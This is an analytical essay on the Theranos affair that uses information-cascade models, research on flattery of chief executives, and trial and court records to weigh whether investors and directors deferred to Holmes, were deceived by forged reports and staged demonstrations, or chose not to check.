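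Cora's evidence is unfavourable. It multiplies the odds by 3/7, which leaves them at 7 to 3 in favour, so she endorses the device anyway. She would have endorsed it whatever her evidence showed, so the next judge learns nothing from her decision. That judge is in the same position as Cora, as is everyone who follows. When the tenth judge endorses the device, the endorsements still reflect only what Ada and Ben saw, and the right level of confidence is still 84%.

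If ten judges had each independently reported favourable evidence, the odds would be 7/3 to the power of ten, or about 4,800 to 1. An investor who mistook the ten endorsements for ten separate checks would put the risk of error at about one in 4,800, when it was about one in six.

The 84% figure depends on what judges do when their evidence is evenly balanced. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review of thirty years of work on the subject, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues assume that such judges toss a coin. Ben's endorsement is then weaker evidence, because it may have come from a coin toss, and the figure falls to about 75%.

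The order in which people judge also matters. Suppose everyone knows that Ada is a very slightly better judge than the rest, right 71% of the time. Ben's unfavourable evidence no longer cancels her endorsement, so he follows her whatever he sees, and so do all the rest. The run of endorsements then rests on one person's evidence. The review calls people like Ada fashion leaders. It mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, voted in reverse order of seniority, as some US Navy courts still do, which stops junior judges from following senior ones. At Theranos, Shultz joined early and brought the others in after him.

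All this assumes that the evidence was presented honestly, but Holmes's admirers mostly saw what Theranos showed them. If the founder runs a demonstration three times in private and presents only a run that went well, a working device will give her at least one good run 97% of the time, and a useless one 66% of the time. Seeing a good run therefore justifies only about 60% confidence that the device works. If she can produce a good run whenever she likes, seeing one justifies no more confidence than the judges started with.

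| What the ten endorsers had to go on | Confidence that their endorsements justify |
|---|---|
| Ten separate pieces of favourable evidence | Over 99.9% |
| Separate evidence, which everyone after the second judge ignored | 84% |
| Separate evidence, which everyone after a slightly better first judge ignored | 71% |
| One demonstration that all ten saw, honestly chosen | 70% |
| One demonstration that all ten saw, the best of three | 60% |
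| One demonstration that the founder could always make succeed | 50% |

An outsider would see ten endorsements in every row. The judges could not easily tell the rows apart either, even one as diligent as Helfet, the surgeon who read Theranos's validation studies.

The result also depends on the judges starting at even odds. A judge who first gives the device only a one in ten chance of working will raise that to about 21% after seeing favourable evidence, and will still decline. If all the judges start with such doubts, no run of endorsements can begin. This may be why Holmes did badly with people who knew the field, such as the partners at MedVenture. They had reason to doubt that a few drops of blood could support a broad menu of tests, so a good meeting was not enough to persuade them.

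### Where the model fits Theranos and where it doesn't

People also behave this way in practice. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite field experiments in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices over their own evidence. They also cite patients who refuse good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue refused them.

Most of Holmes's admirers were in a worse position than Cora, who had some evidence but ignored it. As far as anyone knows, Kissinger had no evidence about the Edison, so he was only adding his name to the list of admirers.

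Shultz had evidence against the company from his grandson Tyler, who worked at Theranos and began warning in 2014 about doctored research and poor quality control, but he set the warnings aside, according to BloombergQuint's *Theranos Directors Pay No Price for Elizabeth Holmes's Fraud*. In an information cascade, people ignore such evidence because several others seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. But Shultz had introduced most of the other directors himself, so if their agreement reassured him, he was relying on his own opinion repeated by others.

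In the model, cascades are also fragile. One unfavourable result that everyone can see lowers the judges' confidence from 84% to 70%. The next judge with unfavourable evidence is then back at even odds and declines. Parloff behaved much like this when he corrected his own story within two months of Carreyrou's report.

Shultz and Roughead asked no questions even then, and Draper was still praising the technology in 2018. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that agreement is much more robust when people are penalized for dissenting. Shultz had recommended Holmes to his friends and saw her every week, so he had a lot to lose by doubting her. That is closer to Eso's troublemaker than to a cascade, although he did not give it as his reason. The cascade explains fairly well how Holmes gathered so many endorsements, but not why the people closest to her kept endorsing her after the news broke.

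### Flattery, fame and leaders' judgement

Some people who hold the deference view also argue that the praise damaged Holmes's own judgement. The most thorough research on whether praise does this to chief executives is *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011).

In January 2001 the researchers sent questionnaires to the chief executives of 1,350 American public companies, chosen at random from those with sales above $100 million, and 572 replied. They also surveyed directors and senior managers who dealt with those executives, and 3,135 answered. They excluded chief executives who departed within three years and cases with too few replies from directors, which left 451 chief executives.

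The survey asked colleagues how often in the past year they had given the chief executive a compliment that slightly exaggerated his or her insight into strategy. On average, they reported doing so 3.64 times, and agreeing with the chief executive's view on strategy without fully sharing it 3.31 times. To measure overconfidence, the researchers asked chief executives to rate their own judgement and leadership, and subtracted their colleagues' ratings of them.

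Chief executives who received more flattery were more overconfident. The simple correlation was 0.24, so flattery alone accounts for about 6% of the variation in overconfidence. The link was stronger after the researchers controlled for other influences. Their estimates work out at nearly half a standard deviation more overconfidence for each extra standard deviation of flattery.

When their companies did badly, the overconfident chief executives were less likely to change strategy over the next two years, and performance tended to stay poor. Some lost their jobs as a result. At companies performing well below their competitors, an increase of one standard deviation in flattery eventually raised the chief executive's likelihood of dismissal by 64%.

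Flattered chief executives received as much bad news from their colleagues as others did. Flattery therefore seems to disrupt feedback by changing how leaders weigh bad news, not by stopping it from reaching them. Making sure that the chief executive sees the quality-control figures may not solve the problem.

This was a survey rather than an experiment, however, and vain leaders may attract flatterers. The results held after the researchers allowed for narcissism and, for 313 chief executives, earlier overconfidence. Applying the findings to Holmes is a bigger difficulty, because the chief executives were almost 55 on average and ran established companies whose shareholders could read the accounts.

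The idea that fame does the damage comes from Hayward, Rindova and Pollock's theoretical article *Believing one's own press* (2004). They argue that journalists like to explain a company's actions by its chief executive's character, and so give that person too much credit, especially when the company acts in a distinctive and consistent way. Hayward said in CU Boulder's *Celebrity CEOs might be hazardous to firms' health, says CU-Boulder professor* (2004) that celebrity chief executives then "believe the hype and see themselves as invincible". The coverage of Theranos fits the argument about journalists well, since reporters told the story of one remarkable young woman and hardly mentioned the chemists.

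Later tests have given the second half less support. Park and colleagues found that chief executives with favourable press coverage also stuck to failing strategies, but the effect disappeared once they accounted for flattery from colleagues. They suggest that chief executives respect the opinions of other business leaders more than those of journalists. *Restaurant celebrity chief executive officer and risk-taking*, a study of restaurant companies, found that a chief executive's celebrity had no significant overall effect on how much risk the company took, though the effect varied with the executive's background.

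Overconfidence may also be less harmful than the argument requires. *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (2022) pooled 199 studies and concluded that overconfident chief executives do not automatically produce worse results, and can create value by taking risks that others avoid. Miao, Coombs and colleagues (2025), in *CEO overconfidence and firm performance*, also found a positive relationship between the two across studies, which was stronger in more assertive and less collectivist cultures. But financial performance is the wrong measure for a medical laboratory, because shareholders can spread their money over many risky companies and profit if a few succeed, while a patient relies on a single potassium result.

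Later research on flattery has mostly addressed other questions. *Too Naive to Lead* reports seven main studies and six supplementary ones, with a total of 4,612 participants, and finds that leaders look naive when people see them rewarding flatterers. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Dark Side of Flattery* describes research by Keeves, Westphal and McDonald, who found that managers who flatter their chief executive quickly grow resentful. That gives a chief executive good reason to distrust compliments, but none of this research tests whether compliments cloud a chief executive's judgement.

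### Whether praise changed what Holmes knew or did

The main objection to the deference view is that it explains why outsiders believed Holmes, but not why she told them things that were untrue. Shultz's failure to ask a question doesn't show that praise misled Holmes too, and that claim needs separate evidence.

Fame can't have been the original cause, because Holmes was making claims to Walgreens by 2010 and to new investors in late 2013, before her *Fortune* cover of June 2014. Private praise is a more likely cause, since Robertson, Lucas and Shultz had all encouraged her by 2011.

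Holmes does not seem to have behaved much like the flattered chief executives in Park and colleagues' survey, who stuck with failing strategies. She gave up the patch, then the microfluidic system, and Theranos began buying other companies' analyzers in 2010. She did keep promising a wide range of tests from a few drops of blood, while the company kept changing how it ran them.

The analyzers are especially hard to reconcile with the idea that praise had convinced Holmes the Edison could do everything, because she would then have had no need to buy them or keep quiet about them. She may instead have been overconfident about the future and thought the next device would make the claims true before anyone found out. Carreyrou leans that way. He said at Stanford that Holmes was "not Bernie Madoff", the financier who ran a huge Ponzi scheme, and that he was fairly sure she had not left university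 planning a long con. Narasimhan and Lane write that she must have known the technology did not perform as promised, but they wonder how far she was deceiving herself.

Settling this question would take a message or testimony showing that Holmes discounted a bad result because of what an admirer had told her. The closest evidence is Ellison's reported advice to ignore complaints, which is second-hand and undated.

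Praise was useful to Holmes whatever she believed. Tyler Shultz testified in March 2017 that she had oversold the technology to his grandfather, George Shultz, to gain a "business advantage". He said she told his grandfather things that were "just completely factually not true", above all that Theranos could run hundreds of tests on a single drop of blood. If Tyler is right, George Shultz's assumption came at least partly from what Holmes told him.

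## The view that people were deceived, not deferential

If Tyler Shultz is right, his grandfather's mistake was to believe a lie. The deception view extends this to nearly everyone around Holmes. It holds that investors, partners and directors saw evidence that would have satisfied a reasonable person, but that Holmes and Balwani had falsified it, so believing it was not deference.

Prosecutors argued much the same at both trials. In its *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), the Ninth Circuit sorts the false statements alleged in the indictment into seven kinds: what the device could do, the company's finances, the demonstrations, the Walgreens partnership, work for the military, the use of other companies' machines, and validation by drug companies. We can't tell from a guilty verdict which of these the jurors relied on, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

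### The investors' binder

From late 2013, prospective investors usually met Holmes, saw a demonstration and received a binder. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2018), the binder typically held a cover letter from Holmes, a slide presentation, reports on Theranos's work with drug companies, financial projections and press articles. Theranos employees had written two of the three drug-company reports, Balwani had drafted the projections, and the journalists had written their articles after interviewing Holmes. To a reader, though, the binder would have looked like several sources in agreement.

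Holmes had been using such reports for years. In April 2010, when she was trying to win Walgreens as a partner, she emailed it three that carried the logos of Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Schering-Plough. The U.S. Attorney's Office, in its *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), quotes her description of them as "three independent due diligence reports", which came from the companies "after their own technical validation". (The brief is an advocate's document, but it cites the trial record throughout.)

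Pfizer had validated nothing. Shane Weber, a Pfizer scientist, reviewed the technology in 2008 and concluded that it was not ready for clinical use, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Shane Weber*. Prosecutors showed him the "Pfizer" report that Holmes had sent to Walgreens. He confirmed that it was identical to one Theranos had sent Pfizer in 2008, and that nobody at Pfizer had reached its conclusions, as Courthouse News reported in *Week 7 of trial is tough on Elizabeth Holmes*. Holmes had therefore given Walgreens, as Pfizer's opinion, a document that had failed to persuade Pfizer. (Prosecutors also say she strengthened the conclusions shortly before sending the reports, so "identical" may be a little loose.)

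Holmes admitted adding the logos and said she meant to show that Theranos did the work together with those companies. Her lawyers got Weber to agree that he had dealt with Theranos for only three months and that Pfizer's relationship with the company began before he arrived. She testified, in the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Elizabeth A. Holmes* (2021), that Weber never sent her his internal report and that she kept talking to other people at Pfizer after January 2009. All of this may be true, but it would show only that Pfizer had not completely ruled out working with Theranos, not that Pfizer wrote Theranos's report.

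Holmes was still sending the reports to investors in 2014. Two recipients, the family investment office RDV and the investor Daniel Mosley, bought shares that October, and both testified that the reports mattered to their decisions. Mosley called the Pfizer study "the most extensive evidence supplied regarding the reliability of the Theranos technology". That is hard to describe as deference, because he had looked for evidence about the device and picked out what would have been the best item in the binder if it had been genuine.

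### Demonstrations that could not fail

Many guests gave a drop of blood and watched a Theranos machine appear to test it. Employees testified that the machine was running a "null protocol", in which it ran without analysing the sample, while staff took some of the blood to other companies' machines elsewhere. Those machines usually give sensible results, so the guest would get a plausible report whether or not the Theranos device worked.

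Walgreens executives and regulators both saw real equipment at Theranos but came away with a false idea of how the laboratory worked. The SEC alleged that in the weeks before the launch, Holmes had employees put Edisons and minilabs in the room where Walgreens executives had their fingers pricked, then ran part of the testing on modified commercial analyzers. She also had staff place many minilabs in a room of the clinical laboratory and led the executives through it, although Theranos never used a minilab on a patient's sample. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, regulators who visited in 2013 followed a path that passed only third-party machines.

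Some investors tried the service at a Walgreens store, with a doctor's order for particular tests. The SEC alleged that Holmes then told employees to remove any test that Theranos could not run from a fingerstick. Other customers were more likely to have blood drawn from a vein. Theranos kept promising Walgreens in 2014 that fewer than 10% of patients would need a venous draw, but the share never fell below 40%.

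Daniel Edlin, a product manager who had been at college with Holmes's brother, testified that Theranos routinely hid failures during demonstrations. After the media owner Rupert Murdoch had his blood tested, an executive emailed Edlin, copying in Holmes, and told him to remove some questionable results from Murdoch's report. Under cross-examination, Edlin agreed that Theranos did not use the demonstrations to "play tricks" on investors. But he also said he had not taken part in most of the conversations that followed them, and the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Daniel Edlin* notes his limited technical knowledge. His account of what he did is therefore stronger evidence than his opinion of what the demonstrations were for.

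Holmes's lawyers also had documents that helped her case. In one email she insisted that Theranos disclose that it drew blood in several ways, and in others she encouraged Rosendorff, the laboratory director, to be open. But the messages between Holmes and Balwani suggest deception. In 2015, while Carreyrou was investigating, Balwani wrote that they should think about revealing that they had a large conventional laboratory, and added, "This will shock people". He evidently knew that outsiders believed something else.

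### Soldiers and revenue

Holmes told investors in 2013 and 2014 that the US military was using the device on the battlefield and on medevac helicopters, and to treat soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq. Jurors heard two recordings of her making claims about military work, including one from December 2013 in which she told investors that Theranos had been doing "a lot of work for special operations command". The SEC alleged that Walgreens had heard as early as 2010 that the analyzer was on military helicopters.

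There was a little truth behind this. The military used Theranos's technology in a study of burns. Theranos also sent a few devices to a base in the United States for preliminary evaluation, and Edlin testified that one flew briefly on a helicopter in Africa, though not a medevac helicopter. The devices at the base could not run the tests the military needed, and no soldier's treatment depended on a Theranos device.

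The financial claims had even less behind them:

| What Holmes presented | To whom and when | What Theranos took in |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast revenue of $223 million for 2011, $464 million for 2012 and $934 million for 2013 | Safeway, mid-2010 | About $500,000, then nothing for two years |
| More than $200 million already earned from the military and drug companies | Partner Fund Management, December 2013 | About $290,000 and $9.6 million |
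| Forecast revenue of $140 million for 2014 and nearly $1 billion for 2015 | RDV and Mosley, autumn 2014 | About $150,000 in 2014 and $1.9 million in 2015 |
| Revenue of $108 million for 2014, as a past result | A potential investor, August 2015 | Little more than $100,000 |

The last row comes from the SEC's complaint, which gives a slightly lower figure for 2014 than the prosecutors did. For December 2013, the Ninth Circuit's opinion records that the fund's Brian Grossman said he understood the whole $200 million to have come from the Department of Defense.

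A founder can make a wild forecast in good faith, and Holmes blamed the projections on assumptions in Balwani's model. That defence is strongest for the Safeway figures. It is weak for 2014, because the year was three-quarters over when investors saw the $140 million forecast. It does not apply to claims about money already earned, or to the cover letter, in which Holmes wrote that Theranos had "grown from cash from its contracts for some time". Theranos had been losing tens of millions of dollars a year and relying on its investors' money.

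The SEC also alleged that Theranos gave its real revenue, a little over $100,000, to the firm it hired to value its common stock. If so, the company had accurate figures while it gave investors a revenue figure about a thousand times larger.

### What the SEC settlement did and did not admit

The SEC brought its civil case on 14 March 2018 and announced a settlement with Holmes and Theranos the same day. Under the terms in the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), Holmes agreed to:

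- pay a penalty of $500,000
- stay out of the boardrooms and executive offices of public companies for ten years
- return 18.9 million shares
- convert her special voting shares to ordinary ones, which ended her control of the company

She and Theranos "neither admitted nor denied" the allegations. Balwani did not settle, so the SEC said it would take him to court separately.

The settlement is therefore poor evidence that Holmes deceived anyone. A person can accept such terms to avoid the cost of a trial, and nobody cross-examined the SEC's witnesses before she settled. The criminal trials later tested many of the same allegations under oath, including those about the demonstrations, the military and the drug-company reports. The account above relies on the SEC's complaint for some details, such as the rows of minilabs and the tests struck from investors' orders.

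The complaint also repeatedly alleges that Holmes "knew, or was reckless in not knowing" that statements were false. Someone who is told what she wants to hear and never checks it might be reckless without lying. But recklessness hardly explains the logos, because Holmes added them herself.

### Mattis asked for the right test

James Mattis told the jury on 22 September 2021 what he had seen as a member of the Theranos board. *James Mattis Testimony & Transcripts*, from the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive, an online collection of the trial record, summarizes his evidence for the prosecution and the defence's questions.

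Mattis first took an interest in Theranos while he was running US Central Command, which oversaw American operations in the Middle East. Holmes described a small device that could quickly run many tests from a fingerstick. Mattis saw its value for casualties and proposed an experiment, within the rules, in which the military would run the device beside its existing equipment and compare the two for accuracy, speed and reliability. "You don't take chances on something like that," he testified. The device had to be proven and certified before anyone used it to treat the wounded.

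Good Morning America reported that emails from 2013 show James Mattis pushing for a trial on large Navy ships. Nobody completed the trial while he was in command, and he knew of no later deployment.

He retired from the Marines that year, joined the Theranos board and invested about $85,000, wanting to have "skin in the game". *Ex-Defense Chief Trusted Holmes, Says He Was Misled on Theranos* (Bloomberg Law, 2021) covered his testimony, in which he called the sum "significant". Holmes was then his only source of information about the company and its technology, and the board papers he saw afterwards supported what she had told him. From a presentation in 2013 he understood that Theranos's own analyzers could run a broad menu of tests and that outsiders had validated them. He did not recall anyone telling him that the device ran only twelve tests, or that Theranos did most of its testing on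 other companies' machines. He said that either fact would have mattered to him and that the board would have had concerns about the launch. He would have supported delaying it and raising more money instead.

Kevin Downey, Holmes's lawyer, established that Mattis had no scientific, engineering or laboratory expertise and depended on others to judge the technology. He also established that the company paid Mattis $150,000 a year and gave him 500,000 stock options, according to KTVU's *Former Secretary of Defense James Mattis testifies in Theranos trial*. Mattis conceded that he had assumed some of what he believed about the number of tests, the launch and regulatory approval. When the prosecutor questioned him again, he said he had assumed in good faith that a result from Theranos came from a Theranos machine.

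Carreyrou's report in October 2015 and the directors' emails that followed raised questions of integrity and transparency for him. He agreed that Theranos urgently needed an independent, blind test of its accuracy, in which the people running the samples don't know the right answers. As far as he knew, nobody completed one while he was a director. He continued to support the company for some months, but after repeated surprises, by about the middle of 2016, he didn't know "what to believe about Theranos anymore". He left the board late that year.

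Mattis is the best witness for the deception view, because he asked for proof and the comparison he proposed was the one the technology needed. His testimony also shows the limits of that view. He wanted a comparison before the device was used on wounded soldiers, but he joined the board without having seen one, in the year Theranos began testing Walgreens customers. Although false board papers explain much of that, since he thought outsiders had already done the validation, they do not explain why he did not ask for an equivalent comparison once he was a director and could insist on it.

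He claimed in hindsight that the truth would have prompted questions, and he had reasons to put it that way. The claim is still plausible, because directors had challenged Holmes years earlier over exaggerated revenue projections.

### Which lies one phone call would have exposed

A lie of this kind works only if nobody checks it with someone who knows the truth, so the deception view is strongest for outsiders who had nobody to ask.

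| Claim | Who outside Theranos knew better | Would one call have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer had validated the device | Pfizer | Yes |
| Soldiers in Afghanistan relied on it | Mattis and the Department of Defense | Very probably |
| Theranos would be in 900 Walgreens stores in 2015 | Walgreens, which had cut its target to 200 | Yes, if Walgreens would discuss its plans |
| Theranos had earned more than $200 million | The tax authorities | No, but audited accounts would have |
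| Patients' samples ran on Theranos's own machines | Presumably the makers of the analyzers it bought | Only if the caller thought of them |
| The machine in the room was testing the guest's blood | Nobody | No |

A caller who asked whether Pfizer had worked with Theranos, or whether the military had tried its device, would have heard a truthful yes. The caller would have heard no only by asking whether Pfizer had written the report or whether the device was treating soldiers. This made the partial truths very useful to Holmes.

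The military claim stands out because Mattis, the person best placed to deny it, was on Holmes's own board. He had commanded US forces in the region until March 2013, and his name among the directors must have made the story easier to believe. Military secrecy rules might have kept him from answering an investor's questions fully, but an investor who called him would still have alerted him to what Holmes was telling people about his own field.

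An investor who called Walgreens to ask about the technology would have been misled further. Holmes had told its executives that Theranos ran nearly all its tests on its own machines, and they believed her and would have repeated the claim in good faith. They had also relied partly on the altered drug-company reports. An investor reassured by both Walgreens and Pfizer was therefore, in effect, relying on Theranos in both cases.

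Visiting the stores was a good way to check whether Theranos was drawing blood from veins. If 40% of customers had venous draws, someone who sent five friends to different stores had a 92% chance that at least one of them would have one. But the investor would then need an explanation, and only Theranos could give one. Grossman had a venous draw at a Walgreens, and Holmes and Balwani assured him that the test had still run on Theranos's device. His fund had also sent them two pages of written questions about the technology's limits and was told there were none. Safeway's top lawyer asked about a rumour of technical trouble and, the SEC alleged, was told there wasn't any. Their questions count against a simple explanation based on deference.

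The staged demonstrations could have fooled even a careful scientist. If a guest had given a second sample to an ordinary laboratory the same day, the results would often have agreed, because Theranos had run the first sample on the same kind of machine instead of its own. To catch the switch, someone had to use Theranos's machine where its staff could not carry the blood away, as would have happened in Mattis's trial aboard ship.

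## The view that investors and partners chose not to check

A staged demonstration could fool almost anyone, but a call to Pfizer would have cost nothing, and Theranos's investors could afford advisers. Holmes's lawyers pressed this point at her trial. According to Courthouse News, they wanted to show that the investors were knowledgeable and knew they were making a speculative bet. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Theranos, The Trial of Elizabeth Holmes, ch. 8* has a blunter subtitle, about "investors with more money than sense".

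An investor chose not to check only if they had a way to find out and knew they were passing it up. George Shultz never examined the technology, but by his own account the question did not occur to him, which would make this a failure to check rather than a choice.

### Kissinger's lawyer and his clients

More than half of the money Holmes raised came through Daniel Mosley, an estate lawyer at the New York firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore. Henry Kissinger, his client for about two decades, asked him to assess Theranos around 2013, according to Iyengar in *What we learned this week in the trial of Elizabeth Holmes*. Mosley read everything Holmes sent him, along with news stories, and wrote Kissinger a memo praising the company's prospects. In September 2014 he told Holmes that he wanted to share the memo with others.

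He then introduced her to families he worked for. The Waltons, heirs to the Walmart fortune, invested $150 million, and the Cox and DeVos families invested $100 million each. The philanthropist Andreas Dracopoulos and two friends of Kissinger's invested another $50 million, and Kissinger invested $3 million. These investments totaled $403 million, the figure in a document that jurors saw. Mosley also invested nearly $6 million of his own. He testified that he had only made introductions and had not encouraged anyone to invest, but an admiring memo from a trusted lawyer is hard to read as neutral.

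He did examine what he understood. BloombergQuint's *Holmes Met Ultra-Rich Backers Through Kissinger's Lawyer* reports that he noticed an unusual clause that let the board set a price for any shareholder's stock and force a sale. He raised his objection through Holmes with the company's lawyer, David Boies, and got the clause lifted for himself and his clients. He also saw that Holmes's shares carried 100 times the votes of other classes, and told the jury that her control of the company "was a good thing".

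So Mosley checked the contract and relied on the binder for the science. He accepted that he might lose his money, but said, "I didn't think I had inaccurate information." He seems to have deferred to a letterhead rather than chosen not to check.

### The DeVos family office

Lisa Peterson came closer to admitting that not checking was a choice. She worked for RDV, which manages the DeVos family's money, and had the job of investigating Theranos before the family decided whether to invest. Holmes told RDV that she was "hand-picking five or six private families". According to Bloomberg (2021), Holmes wanted to avoid larger investment firms because they might press her to take the company public. Those firms were also the most likely to employ people who understood assays.

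Peterson summarized the binders and a phone call with Holmes, then visited Theranos in October 2014 with three members of the family. The meeting lasted four or five hours. Cheri DeVos had her blood tested in another room, and Peterson didn't think she ever got the results. The family had been talking about investing $50 million, but Holmes mentioned that other families were putting in $100 million. The visitors discussed it among themselves for about 15 minutes and settled on $100 million too, without learning anything more about the device in that time.

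Lance Wade, one of Holmes's lawyers, showed Peterson that she had missed Theranos's address and website at the bottom of each page of the "Pfizer" report. She had also missed a disclosure on Theranos's own site that it ran the tests in its laboratory, not in the Walgreens stores, and a warning in the investment contract that the company's information was "not necessarily a thorough or exhaustive description" of the business. Peterson replied that she had not recognized the address and that RDV had also relied on what Holmes told it in person, according to the Almanac, a local newspaper.

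The contract language is a weak argument for the defence, because a warning that information may be incomplete doesn't tell anyone that it is false. The web address is a better argument, because a reader who wondered why Pfizer would print another company's web address on its own report might have rung Pfizer.

Wade also asked whether anybody had got in the way of her checks. Peterson admitted to a "fear" of missing out, and said that if RDV probed too deeply into the Walgreens partnership, "we wouldn't be invited back to invest". Financial Advisor published this testimony along with her defence of her work, in which she said that RDV had received satisfactory answers that differed from what emerged later. Both statements can be true, because she got false answers to some questions and held back others for fear of losing the deal.

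### The fund that asked the most

Brian Grossman's firm, PFM, specialized in health care, and he put three analysts on Theranos for two months. They consulted industry, regulatory and medical experts. He interviewed a Stanford professor who had helped Holmes start the company, and toured the laboratory and the factory. He asked some questions several ways so that there would be "no ambiguity" about what the technology could do. He also went to a Walgreens store for a blood test and deliberately did not tell Theranos. He noticed that his blood was drawn from a vein and that the results took longer than the four hours Theranos advertised. Balwani blamed a "highly unusual test" that Grossman's doctor had ordered.

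Grossman wanted to speak to United Healthcare, an insurer whose interest in Theranos had impressed him, and to Walgreens. Balwani refused the first request and discouraged the second, saying such calls "wouldn't look good", according to The Irish Times' *Professional investor tells of being duped by Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes*. PFM could have called anyway, but it accepted the refusal and bought $96 million of shares in February 2014.

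The fund's own emails were the defence's best evidence. One analyst was surprised that Theranos had done so much in secret and wrote that it "sounds sci-fi to me". Just before the deal closed, as The Almanac (2021) reported, an analyst warned colleagues of several problems:

- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, might order Theranos to stop because it had not cleared the tests.
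- Theranos lacked adequate data to win approval for many of them.
- "We already know that" some tests lose accuracy when miniaturized.

These are serious warnings, and the last one concerns the problem Theranos claimed to have solved. But they cover the risk that Theranos might fail to get its tests approved or might have to keep drawing some blood from veins, not the fact that it ran most of its tests on other companies' machines. PFM weighed a known regulatory risk and bought shares at a price that made sense only if the other claims were true. *Unsealed Investor Suit Alleges Specific Lies by Theranos* (Parloff, 2016) summarizes PFM's complaint, which alleged that Holmes and Balwani had said their own technology already covered 99.9% of all laboratory requests.

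### Two early investors who came back

Chris Lucas and Alan Eisenman first invested in Theranos in 2006 and bought more shares in 2013. Lucas ran Black Diamond Ventures, and his uncle Donald chaired Theranos's board. Theranos did not give Lucas the detailed financial statements he usually received from companies, and he said there was "not a high degree of transparency". He trusted his uncle and liked Holmes, so he invested another $5.4 million in late 2013.

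Eisenman, a money manager in Houston, and his family invested about $1.2 million in Theranos in 2006 after he had a five-minute phone call with Holmes. He then spent years asking for information. In July 2010 emails included in a trial exhibit, he complained to Carolyn Balkenhol of Theranos that two messages had gone unanswered and begged for a reply that day. She replied that she had no news and had assumed that telling him so would only frustrate him.

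Holmes eventually offered to buy him out for at least five times what he had paid, but he refused. In 2013 the family put in another $99,990, according to the Mountain View Voice. Two years later he also refused a lawyer's offer of about $15 million for the shares. Accounts of the best offer differ. Today's General Counsel's *2000 % ROI Wasn't Enough For This Cowboy* (2021) puts it at about $20 million, roughly 17 times his stake, while KTVU's *Elizabeth Holmes trial updates* puts it at more than 20 times. He said he held on because he didn't have enough information about the sale. He told a prosecutor that the shares were now worth "zero."

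Eisenman fits this view better than any other investor. He knew for years that Theranos would not answer him, yet he bought more shares. He also demanded more information before selling than before buying. Holmes's offer to pay five times the original price for his shares may even have reassured him, since it suggested that she believed in her company.

### What asking seemed to cost

A hypothetical example illustrates Peterson's fear of losing her place. An investor can buy $100 million of shares and thinks there is a 30% chance that the technology works. If it works, the stake will be worth $1 billion, a gain of $900 million. If it doesn't, the investor loses the $100 million.

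An investor who doesn't check has a 30% chance of gaining $900 million and a 70% chance of losing $100 million, an expected gain of $200 million. A perfect check would let the investor stay out whenever the technology was useless, raising the expected gain to $270 million, so the check is worth $70 million. But asking for it might annoy the founder into withdrawing the offer, and the investor would then lose the whole expected gain of $270 million. If the chance of that is more than 70 in 270, or about 26%, the investor expects to gain more by not asking.

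| Investor's estimate that the technology works | Expected gain without checking | Expected gain with a check, if the place is safe | Risk of losing the place at which checking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | $90 million | 100% |
| 30% | $200 million | $270 million | 26% |
| 80% | $700 million | $720 million | 3% |

The last row shows how deference strengthens this incentive. An investor whom Kissinger and several other admirers have already persuaded expects to gain so little from a check that even a 3% risk of offending Holmes makes it seem not worth doing.

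By this calculation, the early investors had a better case for investing without checking than the families who invested in 2014. Theranos was by then valued at about $9 billion, so a tenfold return would have required it to be worth $90 billion. If the best likely outcome was to triple the money, the investor who estimated a 30% chance of success would expect to lose $10 million by investing without checking, and should have checked or stayed out.

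It also assumes that investors who check risk losing their place in the deal. PFM asked dozens of questions and kept its place, though Theranos refused one request outright. Theranos was running out of cash during the negotiations, so PFM was in a stronger position than it knew. Eight months later, Peterson may have been right that Holmes had other families waiting to invest. But Peterson could have called Pfizer without telling Holmes, just as Grossman had his blood tested without telling her.

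The calculation also considers only the investor. Wrong test results could harm patients, and honest companies in related fields suffered too. *Sorry you asked?* (Cook-Deegan, Geary and colleagues, 2024), a study of genetic testing, lists the collapse of Theranos among the events that tempered investment in molecular diagnostics.

### Walgreens and the consultant it stopped inviting

Walgreens had far more information than any investor, and its customers bore the risk. Much of what we know about its decisions comes from a lawsuit by patients in Arizona and California. In *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Walgreens' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023), the patients' lawyers argue that Walgreens knew the tests were unreliable or blinded itself to the fact. In its *Motion for Summary Judgment as to All Class Claims* (2023), Walgreens calls itself a victim that investigated for years. Each side chose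 its quotations from the same record, so it helps to read the filings together.

Walgreens and the patients' lawyers agree that Walgreens hired experts from the start. In April 2010 a team from Johns Hopkins, including the directors of two of its laboratories, met Theranos and called the technology "novel and sound". The patients' lawyers point out that the meeting lasted four hours, that the team reviewed data supplied by Theranos, and that its two-page report disclaimed any endorsement. Walgreens itself mentions that one of the directors had been discussing a partnership with Theranos for two years. A Walgreens vice president who used to work for LabCorp, a big laboratory company, also read the false drug-company reports and found Theranos "state-of-the art".

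Kevin Hunter, who ran a laboratory consulting firm, joined that spring. Walgreens quotes his June report, in which he said that Theranos could be a "game changer", and his remark after an August visit that Walgreens was "on to something significant". The patients' lawyers quote his recommendations. He wanted Walgreens to:

- have a reputable laboratory run the same samples in parallel
- place a project director at Theranos's office in Palo Alto
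- tour the laboratory itself
- open the device to see how it worked

Hunter was excited by the idea but wanted proof of it. When Theranos said that about 25 tests were ready and hundreds more could follow within weeks, he told Walgreens this was impossible. According to the patients' lawyers, Walgreens did none of the four things and asked him to stay away from meetings so that it could "get this thing done". One executive told him to assume that the technology was "going to be real". Walgreens replies that its witnesses never heard him say the technology did not work or advise against the deal. That may be accurate, but Walgreens would not let him open the device, so he could hardly have said whether it worked.

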